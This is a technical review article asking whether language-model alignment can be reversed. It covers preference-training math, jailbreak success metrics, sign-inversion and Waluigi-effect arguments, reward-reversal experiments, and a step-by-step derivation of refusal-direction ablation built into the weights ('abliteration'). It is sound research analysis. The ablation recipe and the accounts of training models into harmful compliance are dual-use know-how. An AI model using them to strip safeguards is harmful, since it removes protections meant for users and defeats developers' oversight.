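# Can the alignment of language models be reversed? Activation steering, jailbreaks, synthetic data and open weights

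## What alignment training changes, and what counts as reversing it

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Developers make one in two broad stages. They first train the network to predict text, most of it from the web, which produces a base model. They then train it further to follow their intended values, which includes declining some requests, and this produces an aligned model. *The AI Alignment Paradox* (2024), by Robert West and Roland Aydin, argues that the better developers align a model, the easier it may become for someone else to realign it with opposing values. To judge that claim, readers need to know what alignment training does to a model and what "reverse" means in each case, because people use the word for several different results.

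### From predicting text to answering people

The small pieces are tokens, meaning words or fragments of words. Given a prompt x, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer y is therefore a product over its tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

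Pre-training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes, to make the token that actually came next in the training text more probable. To do this well, the model has to learn grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning. It also learns the web's errors, prejudices and political arguments from every side. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population holds. Developers may want a model to know about the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers. Pre-training does not separate the two, and it does not favour useful answers either. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) points out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's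 instructions.

Their remedy, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became the standard method. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to make those answers more probable. This step, supervised fine-tuning, is the same next-token training as before on a much smaller and more carefully chosen text (about 13,000 prompts). Contractors then ranked alternative answers, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Under a common assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, B) − r(x, A))), so only the difference between the scores matters. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring answers. Contractors preferred the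 answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

Ouyang and colleagues state that they aligned the model to the preferences expressed by a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to "human values" in general. "Aligned" in this sense means trained toward a target that somebody chose.

The reinforcement learning step solves this problem:

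maximise the average of r(x, y), minus β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The average runs over training prompts x and answers y that the model π itself produces, so the first term rewards the model based on what it tends to write. The second term penalizes drift from π₀, a frozen copy of the model from before this step. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift as the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the new model's answers. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and large when the new model often writes things that the old one would hardly ever have written. β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for including it. The reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and without the penalty the model can collapse into repeating a single high-scoring answer.

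In the standard recipe, π₀ is the model after supervised fine-tuning. *Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) treats alignment as one step and defines π₀ as the model before any safety training. People use this second definition when they speak of "reward minus the KL divergence from the base model".

The problem has an exact solution on paper:

π′(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

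Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The ideal aligned model is the old model with its answers reweighted. If two answers were equally likely before training and their rewards differ by 2, the higher-reward one becomes about 7 times as likely as the other when β = 1, and about 55 times as likely when β = 0.5. But the exponential never reaches zero, so in this idealised solution every answer the old model could give remains possible, even if it becomes rarer.

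Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same solution to do without a reward model. Rearranging the formula gives the reward as β · log(π′ / π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. Training can then work directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

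### How much of the model changes

Alignment training changes less than one might expect, at least in older models. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) examined how the base model of Llama-2-chat, an aligned model from Meta, ranked each token in the chat model's answers. On average, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The tokens that had shifted were mostly stylistic.

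Even a base model will keep refusing once an answer opens with an apology and a refusal, because such texts usually continue that way. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that, because the later tokens of a refusal are already probable given the first few, training has little left to correct there and learning concentrates at the start of the answer. Researchers call this shallow alignment, and it is not inevitable. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety as they answer, and reports a KL divergence from the base model that stays high throughout the answer on safety prompts and very low on general ones. A large divergence shows that training changed the model deeply, but does not by itself show that the change is hard to undo.

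Alignment training affects the stances a model expresses as well as what it refuses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked Llama and Qwen models 550 value-laden questions at many points during training, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the change in stances, and it did so early. In one run with a small Llama model, the share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 0.38 within the first tenth of the training steps. Preference training on standard data usually changed stances much less, because the preferred and rejected answers in such data tend to express the same values. Preference training could change stances when the researchers built pairs with a clear gap in values.

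Fine-tuning can move a model's political preferences in either direction. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. They fine-tuned eleven copies of one Llama base model on mixtures running from all-Republican to all-Democratic answers. On questions covered in training, the copies' agreement with the Democratic side ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture brought every copy back to the middle. DPO on balanced data left the copies close to where they had started, and shifting the extreme ones took a clear majority of opposing answers. Whether retraining reverses a preference therefore depends on both the method and the strength of the original preference.

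### Prompts, activations and weights

Retraining changes the model's weights, which otherwise stay fixed while people use it. Activations are the numbers the network computes anew for each text as it turns a prompt into an answer. At each layer, they can be treated as a vector, a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Adding a fixed "steering vector" to them changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights. The prompt is the model's input text, including any standing instructions (the system prompt) that come before the user's words.

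How much of a model a person can see and change depends on how they access it. Someone typing into a chat window controls only their own messages. A programming interface, or API, usually also lets them set the system prompt and adjust how tokens are sampled, and makes it easy to repeat requests. Some providers also return a few token probabilities, or fine-tune a copy on the customer's data, but the weights and activations stay on the provider's machines. Someone who downloads the weights can read and alter activations, edit or retrain the weights, and see the probability of every token. West and Aydin note that access to internals is usually unavailable for the most popular models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Emulated disalignment, a method from Zhou and colleagues, combines the token probabilities of two models. It does not require access to the weights, but it does need complete probabilities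 over a shared vocabulary, so it also suits open models best. Rewriting an answer after the model has given it requires only the answer.

### Three outcomes that people call reversal

Refusal removal makes a model answer requests it was trained to decline. A model can also come to take the opposite stance on one topic, such as a war or a disputed territory. A third change is general malevolence, where a model gives harmful or ill-meant answers across unrelated subjects. West and Aydin use "misalign" to mean realigning a model to opposing values. Their definition covers the opposite stance and general malevolence but not refusal removal, because a model that only stops refusing has not acquired an opposing value.

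A model that no longer refuses questions can still give politically biased answers. Ju-Chun Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament who also teaches at National Taiwan University, examined this in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026). Ko compared a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a Chinese model, with a copy whose weights somebody had edited to remove refusal. The original refused in 26 of 243 open answers, nearly all of them about the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, while the edited copy never refused. But when the edited copy was asked whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, its probability of answering yes was still 0.77 in Traditional Chinese characters, 0.98 in Simplified characters and 0.80 in English.

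The edit shifted the Qwen copy's stance towards Taipei by 0.25 to 0.38 on a scale from −1 (Beijing's position) to +1 (Taipei's). A similar edit to a model from the American company NVIDIA shifted its stance by 0.06 at most. A four-sentence system prompt had a much larger effect, taking the edited Qwen to between 0.93 and 0.97 on the questions about sovereignty. Ko points out that the prompt contains the facts being tested, so the result measures how readily the model follows its context.

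Even a model that never learned to refuse harmful requests can be far from generally malevolent. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested such a version of GPT-4o. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The model scored 7% for misalignment on 44 test prompts, all because of a few narrow areas. It became broadly misaligned only after the researchers fine-tuned it on bad advice, for instance on car maintenance.

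Removing refusal can have side effects. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) found that models with refusal edited out bet on a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points in one model family and 7.4 in another, and used fewer words of uncertainty. But optimism is hardly the opposite of what the developers had trained.

### Counting refusals and successes

The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of answers that are refusals, and the easiest way to estimate it is to search for stock phrases of apology. Such a search can miss answers that deflect without refusing outright. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models did this in 23% of their Chinese-language political answers, by sending users to official channels or hedging heavily, against 2% in English. A search can also count answers as refusals when they aren't. In *Is Abliteration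 Getting Harder?* (2026), phrase matching gave a refusal rate of 43.3%, while a trained judge model gave 35.0% for the same 71,926 answers.

Research on jailbreaks, prompts that get an aligned model to give answers it was trained not to give, mostly reports an attack success rate:

attack success rate = requests with at least one successful answer / all requests tested

The numerator depends on how many attempts are allowed, since one success is enough, and on what the judge accepts as a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, so an attack that works 1% of the time reaches about 60% after 90 tries. One translation-based attack scored 96.0% when the judge only looked for missing refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language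 model graded the answers against a rubric. The researchers read the 50 final answers from one of the target models and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

The rubric comes from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), who proposed it in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1, so a vague and unconvincing answer scores as low as a refusal. Compared with human ratings of 1,361 answers, phrase matching overstated success by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the rubric was off by 0.01. Later judges are fairly accurate, but their accuracy varies. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six of them with human labels and found F1 scores, which penalise both false alarms and missed successes, from 81.2% to 92.5% on one dataset.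 False alarms matter most here because each one counts a failed attack as a success. Even an accurate judge can't make a test valid if its prompts are unsuitable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticises a well-known comparison in which attacks did best on "political activities", arguing that those prompts were not really harmful.

Even a real answer may be a bad one. The model may not know the subject, or the attack may have garbled the question or distracted the model from it. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a neat way to measure the damage in *The Jailbreak Tax*. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, then applied jailbreaks and marked the results. The tax is the share of the original accuracy that goes missing among the answers that get through:

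jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

Every attack got past the refusals on mathematics. Some attacks that heavily reworded the question reduced accuracy by up to 92%, while filling the prompt with many example dialogues reduced it very little. The models could therefore still do mathematics after being trained to refuse it, and the loss of accuracy came from the attacks that reworded the question.

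Stronger models lose less capability when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks on five science benchmarks. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Editing the weights can reduce capability even less. Across the 42 edited models in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, average capability changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 percentage points.

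## The argument that alignment can be turned to opposite values

West and Aydin's paper is a short opinion piece published in the magazine *Communications of the ACM* in March 2025. It reports no experiments of its own. Its argument has three steps, some better supported than others.

The argument starts from the premise that knowing what is good requires knowing what is bad, and vice versa. West and Aydin point out that developers often define good behaviour as the absence of bad behaviour. Their example is Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic in which a language model, rather than a person, gives the feedback for training. Anthropic presents its goal as "harmlessness", which a model can hardly learn without some grasp of harm. This is difficult to dispute, since a model that declines harmful requests and answers harmless ones has to tell them apart. But base models have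 already been trained on plenty of propaganda and replies to it, so much of this knowledge comes before alignment training. The premise alone does not show that alignment training adds to the danger.

The next premise is that training separates the distinction between good and bad from everything else that varies in the data. Suppose the harmful answers in a training set were also mostly short and rude. A model could learn to avoid all three traits together, and anyone who pushed it towards harm would also make it curt. If the set contained harmful answers of every length and tone, the model could learn about harm separately. West and Aydin assume that better alignment training separates good and bad from other traits more fully.

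Common training data may not isolate values very well. In the standard preference pairs that Bhatia and colleagues examined, the two answers differed mostly in length, tone and writing style, so a model trained on them gets an unclear signal about values. But this finding concerns stances on topics such as immigration. With dangerous requests, the contrast between refusing and complying is much clearer, and training may well isolate it.

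The last step of the argument is that once a model has isolated the distinction, it may be easier to flip the model's behaviour along it without changing anything else. West and Aydin call this a "sign-inversion" attack, because it resembles changing a number from plus to minus while keeping its size. The attacker needs a way to reach the distinction, and they describe three. Someone with access to the activations can add or subtract a steering vector, someone who can only type prompts can write a jailbreak that pushes the model into another persona, and someone who only sees the answers can train a value editor to rewrite them.

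In the paper's running example, to "misalign" a model is to turn its neutral answer about Vladimir Putin's war in Ukraine into a pro-Putin one. According to a footnote, the example is not meant to endorse either side, so the argument should hold for any values. If a government trained a model thoroughly to repeat its propaganda, that training should also make the model easier for the government's critics to reverse. The "good vs. bad" distinction is described in another footnote as a simplification, since different groups of users hold opposing values. Many values also have more than one alternative. Someone who dislikes a model's support for immigration might want it to favor closed borders or a quota, or to express no opinion, and reversing the sign of a steering vector gives only one of these.

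### A weak claim and a strong one

Two claims are easy to confuse. The weak claim is that the methods for aligning a model can be used to give it any values. The strong claim is that the better aligned a model is, the easier its alignment is to reverse. The weak claim could be true even if better alignment made reversal harder.

West and Aydin argue for the strong claim and mostly take the weak one for granted. They support the strong claim largely with illustrations. They cite experiments in which steering vectors changed many kinds of behaviour, and a theoretical result that a long enough prompt can amplify whatever misalignment remains in a model. Neither shows by itself that better alignment helps the attacker. Their figure, which is a drawing and not a plot of measurements, compares a strongly aligned model with a weakly aligned one. In it, the strongly aligned model's activations that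 lead to pro-Putin answers form a separate cluster, so a fixed shift moves the activations for a neutral answer into that cluster. In the weakly aligned model, the pro-Putin activations are mixed with the rest, and the same shift often fails to reach them. The figure is useful mainly for showing what researchers would have to measure.

According to the subtitle and the main statement of the thesis, better alignment may make realignment easier. This is a hypothesis, and the paper ends with a call for others to formalise and investigate it. The figure caption omits the "may" and states that a better-aligned model is more easily subverted in all three scenarios. That would be a general law, and a single well-aligned model that proved hard to invert would refute it.

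"Better aligned" also needs a definition. If it means more resistant to jailbreaks, a better-aligned model can't also be easier to jailbreak, and the strong claim is false by definition. The claim only makes sense if researchers measure alignment in ordinary use separately from vulnerability to jailbreaks.

### The Waluigi effect

Cleo Nardo had made a similar argument in 2023 and called it the Waluigi effect, after the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's video games. *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, a reply to Nardo, restates the definition, which is the strong claim without the "may": training a language model to satisfy a desirable property P makes it easier to get the chatbot to satisfy the exact opposite of P.

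Part of Nardo's argument is that language models learn from text, and text that states a rule often goes on to show someone breaking it. A novel that opens under a strict tyranny will probably have a rebel in it, and a forum that bans a topic probably has users who keep raising it. Describing a chatbot as strictly loyal could therefore also make a secretly disloyal chatbot more plausible.

Nardo also had a more abstract argument, about how much information it takes to describe a character. Politeness, honesty and political leanings are complicated concepts, so picking out a polite, honest character from everything a model could imitate takes a lot of information. Once the model has found that character, its opposite needs only a few changes of sign. In symbols, where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x and K(x | y) is the length when y is already given:

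K(opposite | good character) ≪ K(opposite)

This is close to West and Aydin's idea of an isolated distinction with a sign. But a short description does not make something likely. Training can make the good character more probable and its opposite less probable, however few words it takes to get from one to the other. The trained model should also be compared with the base model, which could already play both characters. A related objection in the reply is that if a property is simple, and both it and its opposite are already present in the data, training for it should not make the opposite easier to elicit. Training could still have that effect for properties the base model had barely learned.

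Nardo also suggested that a chatbot would turn into its opposite if the conversation went on long enough. A villain can pretend to be good for a while, but a good character never behaves like a villain, so a change from good character to villain would be permanent. This argument overlooks that each good answer makes the villain less likely. Suppose the good character always answers A, the villain answers A or B with equal chances, and both characters are equally likely at the start. Every A doubles the odds in favour of the good character, so after ten of them the villain's probability is 1/1025. Even in an endless conversation, the chance of ever seeing a B is only one half.

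The result changes if the model can take in only the last ten answers. The villain's probability then never falls below 1 in 1,025, so a B will eventually appear. With the last hundred answers in view, the floor is about 1 in 10³⁰, which is negligible. This version of the effect therefore depends heavily on how much of a conversation the model can take in, and real models are not perfect reasoners of this kind.

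The evidence at the time came mostly from conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile in early 2023. West and Aydin open with one of them, a long exchange with a *New York Times* reporter. These conversations show that a chatbot can take on a hostile persona, but they can't establish that alignment training caused it, because nobody ran the same conversations with the base model. Poor fine-tuning could produce the same hostility, and so could greater ability, since a more capable model is better at following strange prompts.

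### Systems that do what they are told

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe a dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future AI that surpasses people at virtually every kind of intellectual work. A misaligned AGI might take power from humanity, while an aligned one does what some group of people wants, and those people might use it to dominate everyone else.

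In that second case, the system already does what the person misusing it wants, so nobody needs to invert anything. The argument therefore supports a worry about alignment research in general, but not quite West and Aydin's worry, which starts from a model whose developers trained it to resist misuse.

Some philosophers think the dilemma follows from the meaning of "aligned", since a completely aligned system does whatever its operators want, including terrible things. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree. They argue that the danger is to everyone outside the group whose goals the system serves, so the conceptual argument fails if that group includes everyone whose interests matter morally. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to seize power without doing everything a tyrant wants. A system that updates its goals whenever its operators change their minds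 is easier to misuse in elaborate ways, but one that keeps its original goals carries a greater risk that its goals will come to differ from theirs.

They conclude that whether the tradeoff holds depends on the techniques, and they think it probably holds for current ones. Without any alignment, a model is too unpredictable to be of much use in a complicated plan, and the methods that fix this give precise control to whoever applies them. They quote the researchers behind Constitutional AI, who warned that their own method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

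Some research might avoid the tradeoff. Robustness research tries to keep a model's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see no equally direct path from it to misuse. A very capable agent with the goal of resisting misuse might also succeed. But customers want an assistant that obeys, and safety researchers often want a system that people can correct, so developers have reasons not to build such an agent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter "necessarily speculative", which seems right for AGI, but the part of their argument that amounts to the weak claim can be tested today.

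### Swapping the preferred and rejected answers

In theory, preference training is indifferent to the values involved. Since the reward model learns only from differences in score, swapping "preferred" and "rejected" in every pair simply turns the best-fitting reward from r into −r. The rest of the procedure stays the same, and its ideal result becomes

π₀(y | x) · exp(−r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Every answer that training would have made more likely now becomes less likely, by the same factor before rescaling. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) studied a partial version, in which someone reverses the preferences on only one topic. The reward model learns the wrong preference on that topic, but training still tries to maximise the same formula.

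The result is different if the reversed training starts from an aligned model, whose output distribution is proportional to π₀ · exp(r / β). Multiplying by exp(−r / β) cancels the reward and leaves π₀, the model from before alignment. The same amount of training in reverse therefore only undoes the alignment, and reaching the opposite values takes about twice as much. In this idealised picture, stronger alignment puts the opposite values further away, so the training formula can't support the strong claim. If the claim is true, the reason must be how a model represents values internally, or how easily someone can find and use that representation.

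Real training is less symmetrical. Bhatia and colleagues had a language model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They then trained the same small Llama model on these pairs twice, once with the supporting answer preferred and once with the labels swapped. With DPO, preferring the supporting answers raised the share of support on immigration by 0.53. Swapping the labels moved the model towards opposition, but opposition did not become its main stance.

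The researchers attribute this to the model's starting point, because it already leaned towards support. The formula gives the same pattern. Suppose a model supports a position with probability 0.80 and opposes it with probability 0.20. If the rewarded answer has an advantage of 1 and β = 1, training multiplies its odds by about 2.7. Rewarding support raises the probability of support from 0.80 to 0.92. Rewarding opposition raises the probability of opposition from 0.20 to 0.40, which is a larger change, but opposition remains less likely than support. This asymmetry doesn't count against the weak claim, because the method accepted both sets of labels, but it does mean that swapping the labels doesn't guarantee opposite values.

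The algorithm also mattered. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, hardly moved the model in either direction, changing support by 0.00 in one case and −0.02 in the other. This is probably because the KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point, and the model moved further when the researchers weakened the penalty. A third method, SimPO, which stops pushing the model once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin, raised support by only 0.15.

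Models pick up much that nobody deliberately chose to teach them. Bhatia and colleagues compared two datasets that developers often use for supervised fine-tuning. In WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, 72.3% of the relevant examples were neutral. In Alpaca, which a language model wrote, 67% were supportive. Models trained on each dataset adopted its leaning, although both datasets exist mainly to teach models to follow instructions.

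### Training on mixtures of opinion

Liu and colleagues ran the broadest test of the weak claim. Their eleven Llama copies, whose answers ranged from wholly Republican to wholly Democratic, were part of a larger experiment on three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. The researchers compared two groups at a time, divided by party, education or religion. They used only questions from American opinion surveys on which the two groups' majorities disagreed: 200 for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

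For each comparison they made eleven training sets, with the first group's opinion in 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10%. They reworded each training question 25 times and kept other questions out of training. Each model then went through one of five training paths, all of which began with supervised fine-tuning. One path ended there, and the others continued with DPO, with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or with both in either order. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that draws several answers to the same prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average.

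The main measure is an agreement score:

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave the majority answer of the first and the second group. A score of 0.5 means the model gave each group's majority answer equally often. If 70% of the training examples are Democratic and the model's agreement with Democrats is 0.85, it has amplified the imbalance by 0.15.

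On questions covered in training, all five paths made the answers favour the majority view more heavily than the data did, for every model and every pair of groups. The paths that ended with GRPO amplified the imbalance least, and letting the model reason before it answered brought the scores much closer to the proportions in the data. On questions left out of training, the models still favoured the majority view, but less strongly, and the effect levelled off once one side had more than about 70% of the examples.

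This is good evidence that training can give a model either side's opinions and even exaggerate them. More supervised fine-tuning could undo the result, but from some starting points, the training paths that included GRPO could not restore balance with any mixture of opinions, even one made up entirely of the other side's answers. This may be because GRPO learns from differences in reward between sampled answers, and a model with a very firm opinion gives the same answer nearly every time, so the rewards hardly differ.

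Liu and colleagues also tried to push finished Llama models towards the other party's answers in five ways. They added a sentence to the prompt that attributed the opposing answer to some source, or an instruction to choose that answer. They applied a steering vector made from the difference between the two parties' answers. They scaled down the weight changes from the last stage of training. And they fine-tuned the model further on the other party's answers. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model first gave its own side's answer and then switched to the other side's. These are the averages for models with two stages of training:

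| Preference after first stage → after last stage | Attributed opinion | Instruction | Steering | Last update scaled down | Further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral → neutral | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Neutral → Democratic | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Neutral → Republican | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Democratic → Democratic | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
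| Republican → Republican | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Democratic → Republican | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Republican → Democratic | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Steering flipped fewer than a third of the answers in every row, and the highest average among models with three stages of training was 0.37. It worked worst on most of the models that had a clear party preference from the start. For models that had the same preference throughout, further fine-tuning was almost the only method that had much effect, and it flipped only a fifth to a quarter of their answers.

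This is the opposite of what we would expect from the strong claim, if a firm and consistent preference counts as good alignment. It is only weak evidence against the claim, because the researchers did not set out to test it and used one kind of steering on one model.

The models that had changed sides during training, by contrast, went back to their earlier preference in about half of their answers when the researchers scaled down the last update. The first preference had evidently survived the later training, even though it didn't show up in the agreement score. Two models can therefore score the same on a survey and differ a lot in how easily someone can reverse their preferences.

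Preferences also passed from one model to another through material unrelated to opinions. Liu and colleagues took pairs of trained Llama models that leaned opposite ways and had each of these teacher models answer 5,000 questions from each of three standard test sets, one of them school mathematics. They then fine-tuned smaller student models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families on the answers. In every combination, the student whose teacher leaned towards the first group agreed with that group more than the other teacher's student did. The size of the gap varied with the teacher's training path, and Qwen students picked up the least. Anyone checking the mathematics answers for political content would probably have found none. For the weak claim, this means that a person can give a model values without stating them anywhere in its training data.

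Still, survey answers are a limited measure of values. The models picked from a short list of options, and the strongest results came from reworded versions of questions they had trained on. A group's majority answer also hides disagreement within the group. Liu and colleagues ran three tests of social bias, but the results did not consistently follow the changes in opinion. Bhatia and colleagues used free-form answers, which are closer to normal use, but they too treat a stance as an outward sign of a value. Neither team tested whether a model acts on its stated opinion during a long task, or what it does when two values conflict. All of the models were also small. A larger model might have more consistent opinions, and changing one might then change others or be harder to do.

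### Reversing a safety reward

Training might be less symmetrical for safety than for opinions on party politics, which have no agreed right answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *HarmRLVR*, examined this with reinforcement learning, first rewarding aligned models for harmful answers to harmful requests. Afterwards the models gave such answers to about 96% of test requests and remained roughly as good at ordinary tasks. They then tried to train safety back in with the same prompts by reversing the reward scale, so that a refusal earned the most and full compliance the least.

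This worked well on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that had received no dedicated safety training. Its attack success rate fell from 29.05% to 0.36%. Its usefulness in conversation, which another language model rated from 1 to 10, fell from 7.22 to 6.39, and its accuracy on other tasks barely changed. The same treatment failed on a Llama model that the researchers had deliberately corrupted. The attack success rate fell only from 96.86% to 96.48%, while usefulness dropped from 7.73 to 2.73 and accuracy from 80.93% to 52.90%.

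*HarmRLVR* calls this a fundamental asymmetry and interprets it as a sign that safety training changes a model only on the surface. One attempt on each of two models is weak evidence that the asymmetry is fundamental. The models differ in more than their history. The DeepSeek model already gave less than fully harmful answers to most of the requests, so training had something to reinforce, while the corrupted Llama almost never did. Because the method was GRPO, the lack of variety that Liu and colleagues describe for firm opinions could have left the corrupted Llama with little to learn from. This can't be the full explanation, because the original Llama was just as one-sided in the other direction, complying fully with under 2% of harmful requests, and training still reversed its behavior.

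Another repair, which limited the corrupted model's weight changes to directions that an existing defence treats as safe, worked better. The model's average harm score fell from 4.96 to 3.33 on a scale from 1 to 5, and its usefulness only dropped to 7.40. The model was still far from safe, but the result shows that the damage was partly reversible and that the failure was due at least in part to the method of repair.

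The corruption was also closer to removing the model's refusals than to inverting its values. The training rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, and according to *HarmRLVR* it came to treat them as routine questions. The tests don't show that the model had adopted harmful goals, or that it would give harmful answers to harmless requests.

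## Removing refusal by deleting a direction in the activations

People can also make a model stop refusing without any further training. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) shows that a direction in the activations controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models. Deleting it made the models mostly answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This is the best-known example of a safety behaviour that is separate from a model's other abilities, as West and Aydin's argument requires. But researchers disagree about what the direction represents and whether there is only one.

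### Finding the direction

Each layer of a language model reads a vector of activations, computes something from it and adds the result back. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. To find a direction related to refusal, they record it while the model reads harmful and harmless requests, and subtract one average from the other:

r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

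This is the difference-in-means vector. It points from the harmless average to the harmful one, and its length is the distance between them. Whatever is equally common in both groups cancels out, but any other difference remains, even if it has nothing to do with harmfulness. If most of the harmful requests were about computers, and few of the harmless ones were, r would partly point towards computers.

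Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. Each layer and token position gives a different candidate for r, so they tested the candidates on a further set of requests. They kept the one that removed refusal best when deleted, among those that also caused refusal when added and whose deletion hardly affected answers to harmless requests. They call it the "refusal direction" because of what it does, but say it could equally represent harm or danger, or something with no simple name.

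### Adding, deleting and reflecting

Let u be the vector r scaled to length 1. The component of an activation x along u is the dot product u · x, a single number. Activation addition shifts every activation by the same amount:

x′ = x + r

Directional ablation removes however much of u each activation contains:

x′ = x − (u · x) u

In a two-dimensional example with x = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), the component of x along u is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. To delete it, we subtract 2u, or (1.2, 1.6), from x. To reflect x instead, we subtract twice as much, which changes the component from 2 to −2.

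| Operation | Resulting activation | Component along u |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Deletion | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Reflection | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2 |

Reflection inverts the sign of the component along the refusal direction, so reflecting twice restores (2, 1). Deletion sets the component to zero. Nobody can tell from (0.8, −0.6) alone whether it used to be 2, −2 or anything else, so the model loses that distinction. Deletion therefore shows that refusal can be removed, but not that values can be inverted. Reflection would probably not invert values either. At most, we would expect a model that answers harmful requests and refuses harmless ones, such as a request for a cake recipe.

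Subtracting r can have the same effect as deletion or push the activation further, depending on where it starts. If r = 2u, subtracting it moves (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6), just as deletion does. But if a harmless request starts at (0.8, −0.6), subtraction moves it to (−0.4, −2.2), which may be unlike anything the model normally computes. Arditi and colleagues observed this drawback in Llama-3 8B. Deletion and subtraction both reduced the refusal rate from 95% to 1%, but subtraction raised the loss more on the original model's answers to ordinary instructions. The loss, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, rose from 0.195 to 0.213 with deletion and to 0.441 with subtraction.

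### Building the deletion into the weights

Directional ablation changes the activations at every layer and every token while the model runs. A single edit to the weights has the same effect. Each part of the network that writes to the residual stream takes some input t, multiplies it by a matrix W and adds the result:

x_after = x_before + W t

Deleting u from both sides gives

x_after − (u · x_after) u = [x_before − (u · x_before) u] + [W − u uᵀ W] t

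If x_before has no component along u, the first bracket is simply x_before. Running the original matrix and then deleting u is therefore the same as running an edited matrix and deleting nothing:

W′ = W − u uᵀ W

It remains to show that x_before never has a component along u. The residual stream starts as the output of a matrix that turns tokens into vectors, so editing that matrix makes the first component zero. Every later edited matrix also adds a vector with no component along u, because

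u · W′ t = u · W t − (u · u)(u · W t) = 0

where u · u = 1. The component therefore stays at zero from the first layer to the last, provided that the edit covers every matrix that writes to the residual stream, along with any constant terms. This edit is the original form of abliteration.

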